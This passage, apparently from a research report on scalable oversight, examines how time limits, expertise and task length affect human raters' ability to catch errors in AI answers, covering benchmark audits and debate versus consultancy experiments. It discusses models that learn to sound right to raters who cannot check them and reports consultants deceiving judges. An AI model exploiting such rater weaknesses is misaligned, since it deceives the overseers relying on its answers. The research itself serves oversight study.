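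Within each kind of task, the relation between time taken and success was also more positive for harder tasks and more negative for more skilled people. The estimated coefficient was −1.90 for one proficient reader on an easy text but +0.55 for one poor reader on a difficult text, for whom taking longer went with a slightly better chance of success even in reading.

None of these figures measures how accurate the same person would be if they took longer over the same task. Goldhammer and colleagues point out that each person can gain accuracy by slowing down even if the slower people in a group do worse. Suppose a fluent reader scores 90% in one minute and 95% in two, while a weaker reader scores 60% in two minutes and 70% in four. Both score higher when they take longer. But if both work at their faster speed, the weaker reader takes longer and scores 30 points less.

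Rating an AI system's answer can resemble either kind of task. Checking a date against a short document is mostly routine reading, and a rater who takes a long time may be struggling. Checking an argument's logic is closer to problem solving, where a very short time may be a better warning sign than a long one. A rule that always treats slow work as bad, or always treats quick work as bad, would probably fail on one of these tasks.

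### Slow raters and slow screens

Time taken can give several different results within one rating experiment. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 crowd workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted from it, and the worker had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and took the gold labels from experts. They scored workers on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

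| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Total time and accuracy, across workers | Almost no correlation (r below 0.04) |
| Time spent on the instructions and accuracy, across workers | Almost no correlation (r below 0.04) |
| Workers grouped into quarters by time spent, with adjustment for other differences | Longer times went with higher accuracy |
| Right and wrong judgements | 55 seconds on average for each |
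| The ten tables compared with one another | Slightly lower accuracy on slower tables, once two outliers are left out |

Workers who spent longer did better only in the adjusted comparison, which controlled for the experimental conditions and for workers' sex, ethnicity, age and attitude to AI. These factors may have hidden the relation in the raw data. The adjusted comparison also grouped workers into quarters by time taken, which limits the influence of extreme times. Someone who left the page open over lunch would weaken an ordinary correlation but would be grouped with the slowest quarter here. Either difference could explain why the two results disagree, and the near-zero correlation suggests that any benefit was small.

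The slower workers approved fewer wrong suggestions, but they also rejected more correct ones. This tradeoff was worthwhile when four of the seven suggestions were wrong, but it might not be in a batch with few errors. Because the workers set their own pace, it may also be that conscientious people both took longer and checked more carefully, and that making the others slow down would not have changed much.

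The comparison between tables gives at most weak support to the idea that hard items take longer. It covers only ten tables, and the slight negative relation appears only when two tables on which workers did very badly are excluded. Workers also spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. The same three tables always came first, so workers may have been slower on them because they were still getting used to the task.

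One of the two outliers shows how time taken can fail to identify a difficult item. The suggested figure for BlackBerry was correct, but only 21% of workers accepted it, far below the 50% expected by chance. To see that it was correct, they needed to know about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. In the drift-diffusion model, the signal was negative for most of them, and more time could have made them more confident in rejecting the figure.

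### How much raters differ in speed

The time a rating takes can depend more on the rater than on the item. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared the same 60 pairs of short stories written by AI models. The students' median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds.

The fastest student had to read about 1,000 words and make six choices per pair. At 108 seconds per pair, this student must have read more than 550 words a minute, even if the choices took no time. A company that discarded everything done in under two minutes would have thrown out more than half of this student's work. The researchers kept it because the student was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace. Leaving this student out changed the share of judgements favouring the reasoning models by 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points,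 depending on the question. Leaving out some of the slower students changed it by as much as 4.1 points.

This suggests that the fastest student had little influence on the results, but it doesn't show that quick ratings were as accurate as slow ones. The students were giving preferences, which have no gold label, and they agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. If the fastest student had chosen at random, leaving them out might also have changed the totals very little.

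### Flagging doubtful labels and measuring the value of time

Time taken is still useful for choosing which labels to check. Smucker and Jethani (2012), in *Time to Judge Relevance as an Indicator of Assessor Error*, proposed it for people who judge whether documents are relevant to a search. Since both items and raters differ in speed, a sensible check compares each time with what one would expect from that rater on that item. Goldhammer and colleagues describe a standard model in which

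expected ln(time) = λ − τ,

where λ is how much time the item demands and τ is how fast the rater works. Suppose that an item usually takes two minutes. A rater who works twice as fast as average should need one, so if they take three minutes, something may have given them trouble. For a rater who usually takes 50% longer than average, three minutes is exactly what one would expect. An unusually long time could also mean that the phone rang, so it is a better reason to ask for a second opinion than to reject the label.

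Such a check will miss answers that are wrong but convincing, because the log would look the same for them as for obviously good answers. In the drift-diffusion model, reversing the sign of v swaps the rates of right and wrong judgments but leaves the times unchanged. With a threshold of 5, a rater takes 15 seconds on average over an item whether v is 0.3 or −0.3, but is right 95% of the time in the first case and 5% of the time in the second.

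We also can't use the log to determine how many errors raters would avoid with more time. Measuring that requires assigning time limits at random and comparing everyone in each group, including the people who finished early. People who used most of their time may have been slower readers or found the items harder, so comparing only them would again mix the effect of time with the effects of reading speed and difficulty.

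Time taken then helps to work out how much extra time raters spend under a longer limit. Suppose that raising the limit from five minutes to fifteen increases accuracy from 70% to 78% and the average time taken from four minutes to six. Raters spend two more minutes per item to gain 8 percentage points of accuracy, even though the limit rose by ten minutes.

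## Long, subtle and specialised tasks fail raters in different ways

Whether extra time improves a rating depends on what makes the task hard. Suppose an AI system summarises a lease and wrongly states that the tenant may leave after 12 months. In a long task, the rater must find the relevant evidence in a large amount of material, such as the clause about leaving in an 80-page lease. In a subtle task, the evidence is in view but right and wrong answers look alike. The clause might allow the tenant to give notice after 12 months and leave three months later. A specialised task needs knowledge or skill that the rater lacks. The clause might match the summary word for word, even though a statute overrides it.

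More time would help these raters to different degrees. A rater who was still on page 40 when time ran out would probably have reached the clause with another half hour. One who read the clause too quickly might catch the word "notice" on a second reading, or might keep misreading it. A rater who has never heard of the statute has no reason to look for it, so they could study the lease all afternoon and still approve the summary.

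### Searching a long document for one flaw

A simple model gives the chance that a rater finds a single flaw as

P(t) = 1 − exp(−t/(cL)),

where t is the time spent, L is the length of the material and c is a constant that is larger for slower searchers (not the number of answer options, as in the formula for guessing). The model treats the rater's attention as landing on one random spot after another. In any short interval dt, a rater who has not yet found the flaw has a chance dt/(cL) of landing on it, so the chance of still missing it shrinks exponentially. A perfectly methodical rater, who read every page once and never lost concentration, would be certain to find the flaw after time cL. In the model, raters reread some parts and skip others, and after the same time they have found it only 63% of the time.

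With an invented value for c of two minutes per page, the formula gives:

| Length | Chance of finding the flaw in 10 minutes | Time needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 63% | 23 minutes |
| 10 pages | 39% | 46 minutes |
| 20 pages | 22% | 92 minutes |
| 40 pages | 12% | 184 minutes |

If raters approve every answer in which they find no flaw, their false positive rate is 1 − P. With a fixed limit of 10 minutes, that rate would be 37% on five-page answers and 88% on forty-page ones, for the same raters and the same kind of flaw.

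Time and length enter the formula only as a ratio, so the result depends on how fast the rater goes through the material. Code reviewers can measure this speed in lines per hour. If a reviewer reading 200 lines an hour has a 63% chance of finding a bug, the model implies a 39% chance at 400 lines an hour and 86% at 100. The model leaves out fatigue, which would make a long session less productive than a short one at the same speed.

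The model also assumes that the flaw is visible in one place. To notice a contradiction between page 3 and page 70, a rater must compare the two pages. A 20-page document has 190 pairs of pages and an 80-page document has 3,160, so the time needed to find a contradiction could grow much faster than the document's length.

Length does less harm when flaws are common. With n flaws, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − exp(−nt/(cL)). If an answer four times as long also has four times as many flaws, a rater will find the first one just as quickly. A long answer with a single flaw is harder to judge, and a larger share of a more reliable AI system's bad answers will be of this kind.

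### Judging summaries clause by clause

Researchers who build systems to write long summaries often skip human evaluation. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found that 119 included no human evaluation of long summaries. Twenty papers described human evaluation as slow, difficult or expensive, mainly because of the length of the summaries and their sources.

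Most of the papers that did use human raters had them give each summary a single overall score. *LongEval* compared this with a more detailed method on 120 summaries, some of science fiction stories and some of biomedical articles. The summaries were a little over 200 words long, and the sources were typically 3,000 to 5,000 words. In the detailed method, raters decided whether the source supported each clause of the summary, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. Three raters judged each summary under each method.

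Raters agreed much more closely when they judged by clause. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters' scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. It fell less, from 11.7 to 9.3, for articles where the researchers had prevented the summaries from copying long phrases from the source.

The study found closer agreement between raters, but it had no gold labels with which to measure accuracy. Raters can agree on a mistake, and an average of many yes-or-no judgements tends to vary less than one overall impression. For the stories, the two methods also used different groups of raters, because the overall scores came from an earlier study. Still, a rater who must judge every clause can't skip the second half of the summary, and skipping is one way people miss flaws in long material.

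To reduce the raters' work, the researchers also tested having each rater judge a random half of the clauses. The resulting scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.89 with the full scores, which means that, ignoring ties, both sets of scores put about 94% of pairs of summaries in the same order. Judging half the clauses is good enough for comparing summaries, but not for catching a single error. If a summary has 20 clauses and one is false, a rater who judges half of them will give it 90% or 100%, close to the true 95%, but will miss the false clause half the time.

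To try to make a long task easier, *LongEval* showed raters the source sentences that a program had matched to each part of the summary. This helped only when the summary was mostly correct or copied heavily from the source. This is likely because an invented claim has no matching sentence, so the rater still has to search the whole source before concluding that nothing supports it.

### When the evidence is in view

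A wrong answer can be hard to reject because it resembles the right one, even when the source text is short and clear. Suppose a medical report states that a drug cut the risk of stroke from 2% to 1%. One answer calls this a fall of one percentage point, and another calls it a fall of 1%. The second is wrong because the risk fell by half, but it contains the right number and differs from the first by only a couple of words. A rater with the same report could easily reject an answer that the risk had doubled. Test writers call a tempting wrong option a plausible distractor.

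Evidence can also be weak in itself, like a slightly odd shadow in a generated image. Weak evidence means a small v in the formula for accuracy at a fixed deadline.

The search model can represent subtle flaws in two ways. Let q be the chance that a rater who looks straight at the flaw recognises it. If every look is a fresh chance, the search simply becomes slower:

P(t) = 1 − exp(−qt/(cL)).

If some raters always recognise the flaw and the rest never do, then q is the share who do, and it sets an upper limit:

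P(t) = q(1 − exp(−t/(cL))).

For a five-page answer, with c still at two minutes per page and q at 0.3, the two versions give:

| Time spent | Every look is a fresh chance | Raters always or never recognise the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 26% | 19% |
| 30 minutes | 59% | 29% |
| 60 minutes | 83% | 30% |

It would take a large experiment to tell these cases apart with a ten-minute limit, but with an hour the difference is obvious. An experimenter who tests only short limits could therefore mistake a permanent inability to see the flaw for a lack of time. Real subtle tasks probably contain some of each. In the experiment on AI-generated images, longer viewing corrected many misjudgements but not all.

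### Estimating difficulty from the raters' own votes

An experimenter who wants to compare subtle items with obvious ones needs a measure of difficulty. Item-response models estimate each item's difficulty and each person's ability from right and wrong answers, which examiners normally mark using an answer key. In *Whose Vote Should Count More*, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009) developed a version called GLAD ("Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties") for cases where nobody knows the right labels.

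GLAD applies to questions with two possible labels. The chance that rater i labels item j correctly is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−αᵢβⱼ)),

where αᵢ is the rater's skill and βⱼ, which is always positive, is how easy the item is. Some invented values show how the two interact:

| | Easy item (β = 2) | Hard item (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled rater (α = 2) | 98% | 62% |
| Weak rater (α = 0.5) | 73% | 53% |
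| Rater who confuses the two labels (α = −1) | 12% | 44% |

A program estimates skill, difficulty and the labels together. It starts with rough values of α and β and uses them, with the votes, to calculate how probable each label is. It then uses those probabilities to adjust α and β to fit the votes better, and repeats the two steps until the values settle. Raters who usually agree with other reliable raters end up with a high α, and items on which reliable raters disagree end up with a low β.

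The estimated skills determine how much each vote counts. In the model, a vote from a rater with skill α shifts the log-odds of a label by αβ. For example, say β is 1, approval and rejection are equally likely beforehand, and a rater with a skill of 2 approves an answer that two raters with skills of 0.5 reject. The log-odds of approval are then 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, or a probability of 73%, whereas a majority vote would reject the answer.

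Modelling item difficulty as well as rater skill can greatly reduce labelling errors. Whitehill and colleagues simulated 1,000 images, half of them easy enough for everyone to label correctly. On the hard half, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%. Majority voting mislabelled 11.2% of the images, an older method that estimates skill but not difficulty mislabelled 8.4%, and GLAD, which estimates both, mislabelled 4.5%.

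They also tested GLAD on a subtle task with real people. Twenty crowd workers labelled 160 photographs of smiles as either enjoyment smiles, which engage a muscle around the eyes, or social smiles. Two certified experts in coding facial expressions provided the gold labels. The majority vote matched the experts on 115 photographs, and GLAD matched them on 125. Labelling every smile as social would have matched them on 102, so the crowd had found the task hard, and GLAD's better weighting of their labels corrected only some of the errors.

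The formula can't account for items that fool most people, because as an item gets harder, the predicted accuracy of anyone with a positive α falls towards 50% but never below it. In *Bias in the Loop*, only 21% of workers accepted the correct emissions figure for BlackBerry. Without a gold label, GLAD would most likely have labelled the figure as incorrect and rated the item as fairly easy, because so many workers agreed.

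GLAD also gives each item one difficulty and each rater one skill. A tax question and a chemistry question might have the same β, although a tax lawyer would find the chemistry question harder and a chemist would find the tax question harder. β also depends on the conditions under which people voted, so a low value could reflect a tight time limit. An experimenter could check this by randomly assigning raters to short and long limits, assuming the two groups have equal average skill, and estimating β separately for each. If an item became much easier under the long limit, that would indicate that raters had lacked time under the short one.

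### Specialised tasks and the accuracy ceiling

On a specialised task, the accuracy ceiling, where the speed–accuracy curve levels off, may matter more than how quickly the curve climbs. The ceiling depends on both the rater and the item, so a chemist may have a ceiling near 100% on chemistry questions and near chance on medieval law. The time allowed includes looking things up but not years of training, because someone who spent three years learning chemistry would count as a different rater.

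GPQA is the best-known attempt to write questions that non-experts would struggle to answer. Rein and colleagues released the set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry in 2023. Experts in each field wrote them to be "Google-proof", meaning that a web search would not reveal the answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises how people did. Highly skilled non-experts got 34% right, spending more than 30 minutes per question on average with unrestricted access to the web. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect.

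Before that adjustment, correcting for guessing gives a k of 0.12 for the non-experts and 0.53 for the experts. QuALITY's timed raters reached 0.31 in 45 seconds. GPQA's non-experts spent at least forty times as long on each question and did worse. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to expertise, but lack of time seems unlikely to explain the GPQA result.

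Showing a ceiling would require scores that level off across several time limits, and these figures give only one point. Non-experts spent half an hour on average, and some may have given up on questions that they could have answered in a day. The question writers were also trying to produce questions that non-experts would get wrong, so 34% is probably lower than the same people would score on typical specialist questions. GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, contains only those that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The non-experts' failure on it is therefore a result of selection, as the hurried raters' failure was on QuALITY-HARD.

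Non-experts answering GPQA had to choose an option themselves. A rater checking an AI system's answer can also read its reasoning, which could help them judge the answer or mislead them. Web research can also help or mislead, and in one sandwiching experiment it made people more confident in wrong answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its index of model performance in September because models had saturated it. A skilled non-expert rating such models' answers would be judging systems far better at the questions than the rater is.

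### Five minutes for an exam question

Experts can also be short of time. This may have affected Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions for AI models built by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed the questions and answers, competing for $500,000 in prizes. Reviewers then decided which questions to accept, so any wrong answer they let into the exam was a false positive.

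Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that more than 70,000 questions were submitted, and that the 13,000 that leading AI models had failed to answer went on to human review. Reviewers with graduate degrees in their fields scored these against a rubric and gave feedback, then organisers and expert reviewers made the final choice in a second round. *Humanity's Last Exam* by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reports that reviewers were to spend three to five minutes on each question, and did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five. This guidance could leave the most time-consuming questions the least thoroughly checked.

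Testing the questions on AI models first probably made the reviewers' job harder. If a contributor's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question goes through to review. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong answers and all of them got past the models. Those 3,500 questions would make up 27% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. A small error rate among submissions could thus have become a large one among the questions sent to reviewers, who had a few minutes to check each.

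In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions using human experts and its own tools. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that FutureHouse found published research directly contradicting the answers to 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the text-only questions. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the answer given was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have only ever made a few atoms of it, that theory predicts it to be a solid, and that published tallies of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

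The makers, Phan and colleagues, ran their own checks in response. They reported in a revised version of their paper that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25% when they counted a question as disputed if even one expert dissented. They considered this closer to FutureHouse's method, so much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may come from the counting rule.

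Neither rule is obviously right. Suppose three experts check a correct answer, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly disputing it. At least one will dispute it 14% of the time, but two or more will do so only 0.7% of the time. Requiring a majority therefore avoids most of these false alarms. But it also dismisses a lone expert who has noticed an error the others missed, which is a real possibility when the error is subtle or lies in a narrow specialism.

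A later check was stricter and found more problems. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had outside experts judge each question, its answer and the reasoning behind it. AI models also attempted each question eight times, which helped to reveal suspicious answers, and a team of internal experts made the final decisions. The outcome for the 2,500 questions was:

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
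|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised, then accepted | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 73% figure is not the share of original answers that were wrong, because some faults were in the wording of the question or in the supporting reasoning. The team accepted a question unchanged only if they saw no serious ambiguity. The faults they list cover the kinds of difficulty a quick reviewer might face, including reasoning that looks correct but contains a subtle error.

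The eight AI models that Zhai and colleagues tested scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. This suggests that the models had often lost points for right answers on the original exam. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because a search that uses AI models to find suspicious answers is best at finding those that differ from the models' own.

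The team recorded 689 questions as uncertain because the experts disagreed, or because a decision required outside sources or specialist knowledge that they did not have. More time per question would have resolved at most some of these cases, since even a group of experts has a limit to its accuracy.

The makers have continued to correct the exam. By spring 2025 they had removed errors that members of the public reported for a reward. In September 2026, Scale Labs announced a new release of HLE-Rolling, a version that the Center for AI Safety had spent a year correcting with internal checks and outside experts. It is meant for use once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original, the point at which wrong answers in the key keep scores from rising further. If 15% of the key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 85%.

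The makers have also produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. When Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted it in October, the top two models scored 68% and 64%, so errors in a few per cent of the answers could determine which model comes first.

Nobody repeated the original review with a longer time limit, so the share of wrong answers caused by haste is unknown. FutureHouse mainly blamed the incentives for contributors, who were rewarded for questions that AI models got wrong. But its staff found papers contradicting the answers by searching the literature, which reviewers could seldom do in five minutes. More time would probably have helped with those questions.

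### Hard to do and hard to check

A task that is hard to do may still be easy to check. Someone may need an hour to solve a difficult sudoku, but a rater can check the finished grid in a few minutes by confirming that each of the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. The rater needs no skill at solving sudokus, because every mistake shows up as a repeated digit.

A long argument with one hidden gap is very different, because the rater can't detect the error from the conclusion and has to check every step. A proof might have 200 steps, of which only one is unsound because it relies on a condition that does not hold. That step may look much like its neighbours, and recognising the missing condition may take as much knowledge as writing the proof. A rater who can follow every sound step could still miss the faulty one and approve the whole proof.

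Checking many steps also makes false alarms more likely. If a careful rater has a 1% chance of wrongly objecting to each sound step, they will raise at least one false objection to 87% of correct 200-step proofs. Reducing this to 18% would require a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step. Raters who have time to investigate their objections can withdraw the mistaken ones. Raters under a tight time limit have to choose between rejecting many correct proofs and ignoring their doubts.

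The time a person needs to do a task is a poor guide to how long a rater needs to check it, because the difficulty of checking depends on what the rater has to certify. A program that sorts lists may take a day to write, but a rater can confirm in seconds that it sorted one list correctly. Confirming that it sorts every list correctly is much more work.

### Items that combine all three

One of the HLE questions that FutureHouse disputed was long, subtle and specialised. It asked how soon a pharmacist must use a single-dose ampule after opening it in a sterile environment. The exam's answer, one hour, cited the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines. FutureHouse read the relevant chapter and concluded, with the support of an independent expert, that the one-hour limit applies to single-dose vials and that an ampule must be used immediately.

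To catch the error, a reviewer had to find the rule in a technical standard, notice that it named one small container and not another, and know that the difference matters. A quick web search could have misled the reviewer. FutureHouse found presentation slides that could lead readers to think the one-hour limit covered ampules, and suspected that the slides had caused the original mistake.

In such cases, time and expertise multiply each other's effects. Take a 20-page document with one flaw, and suppose that 20% of non-experts and 90% of experts would recognise the flaw on reading the right passage. With c at two minutes per page, the version of the search model in which raters always or never recognise the flaw gives these chances of finding it:

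| | 10 minutes | 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 4% | 18% |
| Expert | 20% | 81% |

Giving the non-expert 80 more minutes adds 14 percentage points, and replacing them with an expert under the same 10-minute limit adds 16. Making both changes adds 77. An experiment that varied only time, with non-expert raters, or only expertise, with a 10-minute limit, would make the factor it varied look fairly unimportant. An experimenter has to test all four combinations to see that the effect of each factor depends on the other.

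## Reading-comprehension debates with limited time or limited access to the text

Researchers have used QuALITY's hard questions, which most raters got wrong under time pressure, and similar questions to test whether advice can replace reading the story. In four studies from 2022 to 2024, advisers who knew the story argued about the answer in front of a judge who had not read it. In two of the studies, judges could search the story under a time limit, and the arguments did not help them. In the other two, judges could not see the story, and those who heard a debate answered correctly about 10 percentage points more often than those who heard a single adviser.

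### Two opposing advisers, or one

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. Two debaters defend opposing answers and are rewarded only for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The method relies on lies being easier to refute than to defend.

Suppose the question is why a captain abandoned his ship. One debater says the captain was afraid and quotes a line in which his hands shake. The other replies that this line comes from a scene after the rescue, and quotes the order the captain had received to leave. A judge who heard only the first debater might never learn about the order.

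In consultancy, a single adviser, the consultant, defends one answer without an opponent, and the judge can ask questions. That answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would do no better than guessing. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound right to raters who cannot check its answers.

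### Ninety seconds with the story and two arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested single-turn debate in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for one of two answers. Each argument had a limit of 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations from the story, called snippets. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

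The judges were 194 crowd workers. They had unlimited time to study the question and both answers, then 90 seconds with the full story. After the story disappeared, they had another 30 seconds to submit an answer. They saw some questions with the story alone, some with the snippets for both answers, and some with the snippets and the arguments. Clicking on a snippet took them to its place in the story.

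The researchers had picked the more tempting of QuALITY's wrong options for each question. Some of these had fooled most of the hurried raters, some had struck people who read the whole story as the best decoy, and about half had done both:

| Who found the wrong option tempting | Story alone | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried raters and full readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
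| Hurried raters only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, and adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points. Judges who said in a survey that they had read the snippets were more accurate than those who had not, but reading the arguments made no such difference. Nearly a quarter of those surveyed had stopped trusting the arguments and ignored them. Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, although length was unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

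Lack of time could explain why the arguments did not help. Two arguments of the maximum length, plus a typical number of full-length snippets, come to about 370 words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take the whole 90 seconds and leave no time for the story. But half the judges who had arguments submitted their answer within 57 seconds. Many were probably skimming by choice, perhaps because the researchers paid them per question. Judges who took longer on average were no more accurate, though this is weak evidence about whether more time would have helped any one of them.

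Parrish and colleagues also tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in a pilot with a separate group of 55 judges, but their two accounts of the results do not quite match. In the main text, they report virtually no difference between 60 and 120 seconds, and slightly lower accuracy at 120 than at 90. In an appendix, they describe small gains from longer limits, largest when judges had only the story. A larger gain would make sense there, because those judges had to find the evidence themselves, while the others had snippets pointing to it.

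On either account the differences were small, but the pilot was a weak test of time. The limit was 60 seconds in the first round, 60 seconds for half the questions and 90 for the rest in the second, and either 90 or 120 in the third. Comparing 60 seconds with 120 therefore also means comparing less experienced judges and writers with more experienced ones. All the limits were far shorter than the time needed to read a 5,000-word story, so the pilot covers only a small part of the speed–accuracy curve.

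### Adding rebuttals and raising the limit to five minutes

In the single-turn study, nobody rebutted the arguments, so misleading ones went unchallenged. For the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had ten new writers rebut the arguments. They also chose the judges more carefully and gave them more time.

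The researchers began with a pilot in which 32 freelancers read the arguments with no time limit and then had up to five minutes with the story. They kept the 16 who did best as judges. A quarter of the time, these judges had spent more than 101 seconds on the first arguments and more than 195 on the story. These add up to 296 seconds, so the researchers set the limit at five minutes per judgement. Judges gave one verdict after the first round of arguments and another after the rebuttals, with five minutes and access to the story each time. In the comparison condition, they saw only the snippets.

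Judges could also abstain. At first, the bonuses made answering worthwhile if a judge was at least 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75% because judges had been more confident than expected.

| When answering paid off | What judges saw besides the story | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | Snippets, first verdict | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
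| 60% sure | Snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| 60% sure | Snippets, second verdict | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| 60% sure | Snippets, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 75% sure | Snippets, first verdict | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| 75% sure | Snippets and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| 75% sure | Snippets, second verdict | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
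| 75% sure | Snippets, arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

Judges made slightly more errors with arguments than without them under the looser rule, and arguments made no difference under the stricter one. Neither arguments nor rebuttals had a statistically significant effect. With only 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a small benefit or harm.

Poor writing was not obviously to blame. When the researchers graded a sample, both sides averaged above 7 out of 10, and most rebuttals clearly answered the opposing argument. But some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and the graders thought that both answers to these could be defended, so a good argument for the "wrong" answer may have been sound.

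Accuracy with snippets was higher here than in the single-turn study, at about 81% against 73%. The longer time limit may not explain the difference, because Parrish and colleagues had also dropped the weaker half of their judges and let the rest skip questions they were unsure of. Either change would raise accuracy on the questions answered.

### Judges who never see the story

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story at all. Their judges saw only the debaters' messages, which could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software marked genuine quotations so that debaters could not invent evidence. A consultant had twice the space, so a round of consultancy allowed the same amount of text as a round of debate.

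The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and most of the others were members of the research team. A judge had no clock. After each round, they stated how likely they thought each answer was, then either stopped or asked for another round. Their score was

S = log₂ p − 0.05n,

where p is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and n is the number of times they had continued. Someone who stopped at once and gave each answer 50% would score −1. A judge who was 90% sure, and right to be, would expect to gain 0.067 points by becoming 92% sure, which is slightly more than the 0.05 that another round cost. They earned the same hourly pay whatever their score, but competed on a leaderboard.

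The researchers also ran sessions in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, played the debaters or the consultant:

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Information gained per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 bits | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 bits | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 bits | −1.20 |
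| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 bits | −1.16 |

Judges were right more often in human debates than in human consultancies (p = 0.04), and in fewer rounds. Human debate was also the only format in which an average round improved the judge's score enough to offset the 0.05 deducted for it. In the other three formats, judges would have scored better by reporting 50% at the start and stopping there. They were right at least 74% of the time, but the scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and the deductions for each round lowered their scores further.

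The size of the benefit from human debate is uncertain. If the sessions are independent, the true difference between debate and consultancy could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 percentage points. The researchers introduced consultancy months after they had started collecting debates, so the mix of judges also changed. The result was barely significant (p = 0.049) in an analysis that allowed for differences between judges.

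With GPT-4, debate and consultancy did not differ significantly. The model debated poorly, quoting about a third as much text per round as people did and often repeating itself. It was also less deceptive as a consultant. When defending a wrong answer, human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time and GPT-4 only 13%. Consultancy fails mainly when the consultant deceives well, so testing it with a poor deceiver makes it look safe. The comparison is also too small to settle the question, because the data are compatible with AI debate having a true advantage of around 10 points or a disadvantage of 15.

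### Judges who stop too early

Michael and colleagues read every human session in which the judge was wrong and noted the causes, often finding several. In 25% of the mistaken debates, the judge had stopped after one round. In another 8%, the judge had changed their mind and stopped immediately. Together these make up roughly eight debates, since an accuracy of 84% in 154 debates implies about 24 mistakes.

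A judge who stops after the opening statements has not seen the debaters reply to each other, and those replies are supposed to make a debate more trustworthy than two separate speeches. In the drift-diffusion model, useful evidence arrives at a steady rate, but in a debate the decisive evidence against a claim may arrive only in the round after the claim is made.

Overconfidence may explain some of the early stopping. When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. A judge who feels that sure expects to gain little from another round. The effort of reading another round may also have discouraged judges from continuing, on top of the 0.05 penalty.

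These figures do not show how many errors early stopping caused. The researchers classified only the wrong judgements, and judges presumably also stopped after one round in some debates that were easy to judge. If those judgements were mostly right, forcing everyone to continue would take a lot of time and fix few errors. Michael and colleagues suggest a less time-consuming rule, which is to require one more round after the first and after any change of mind.

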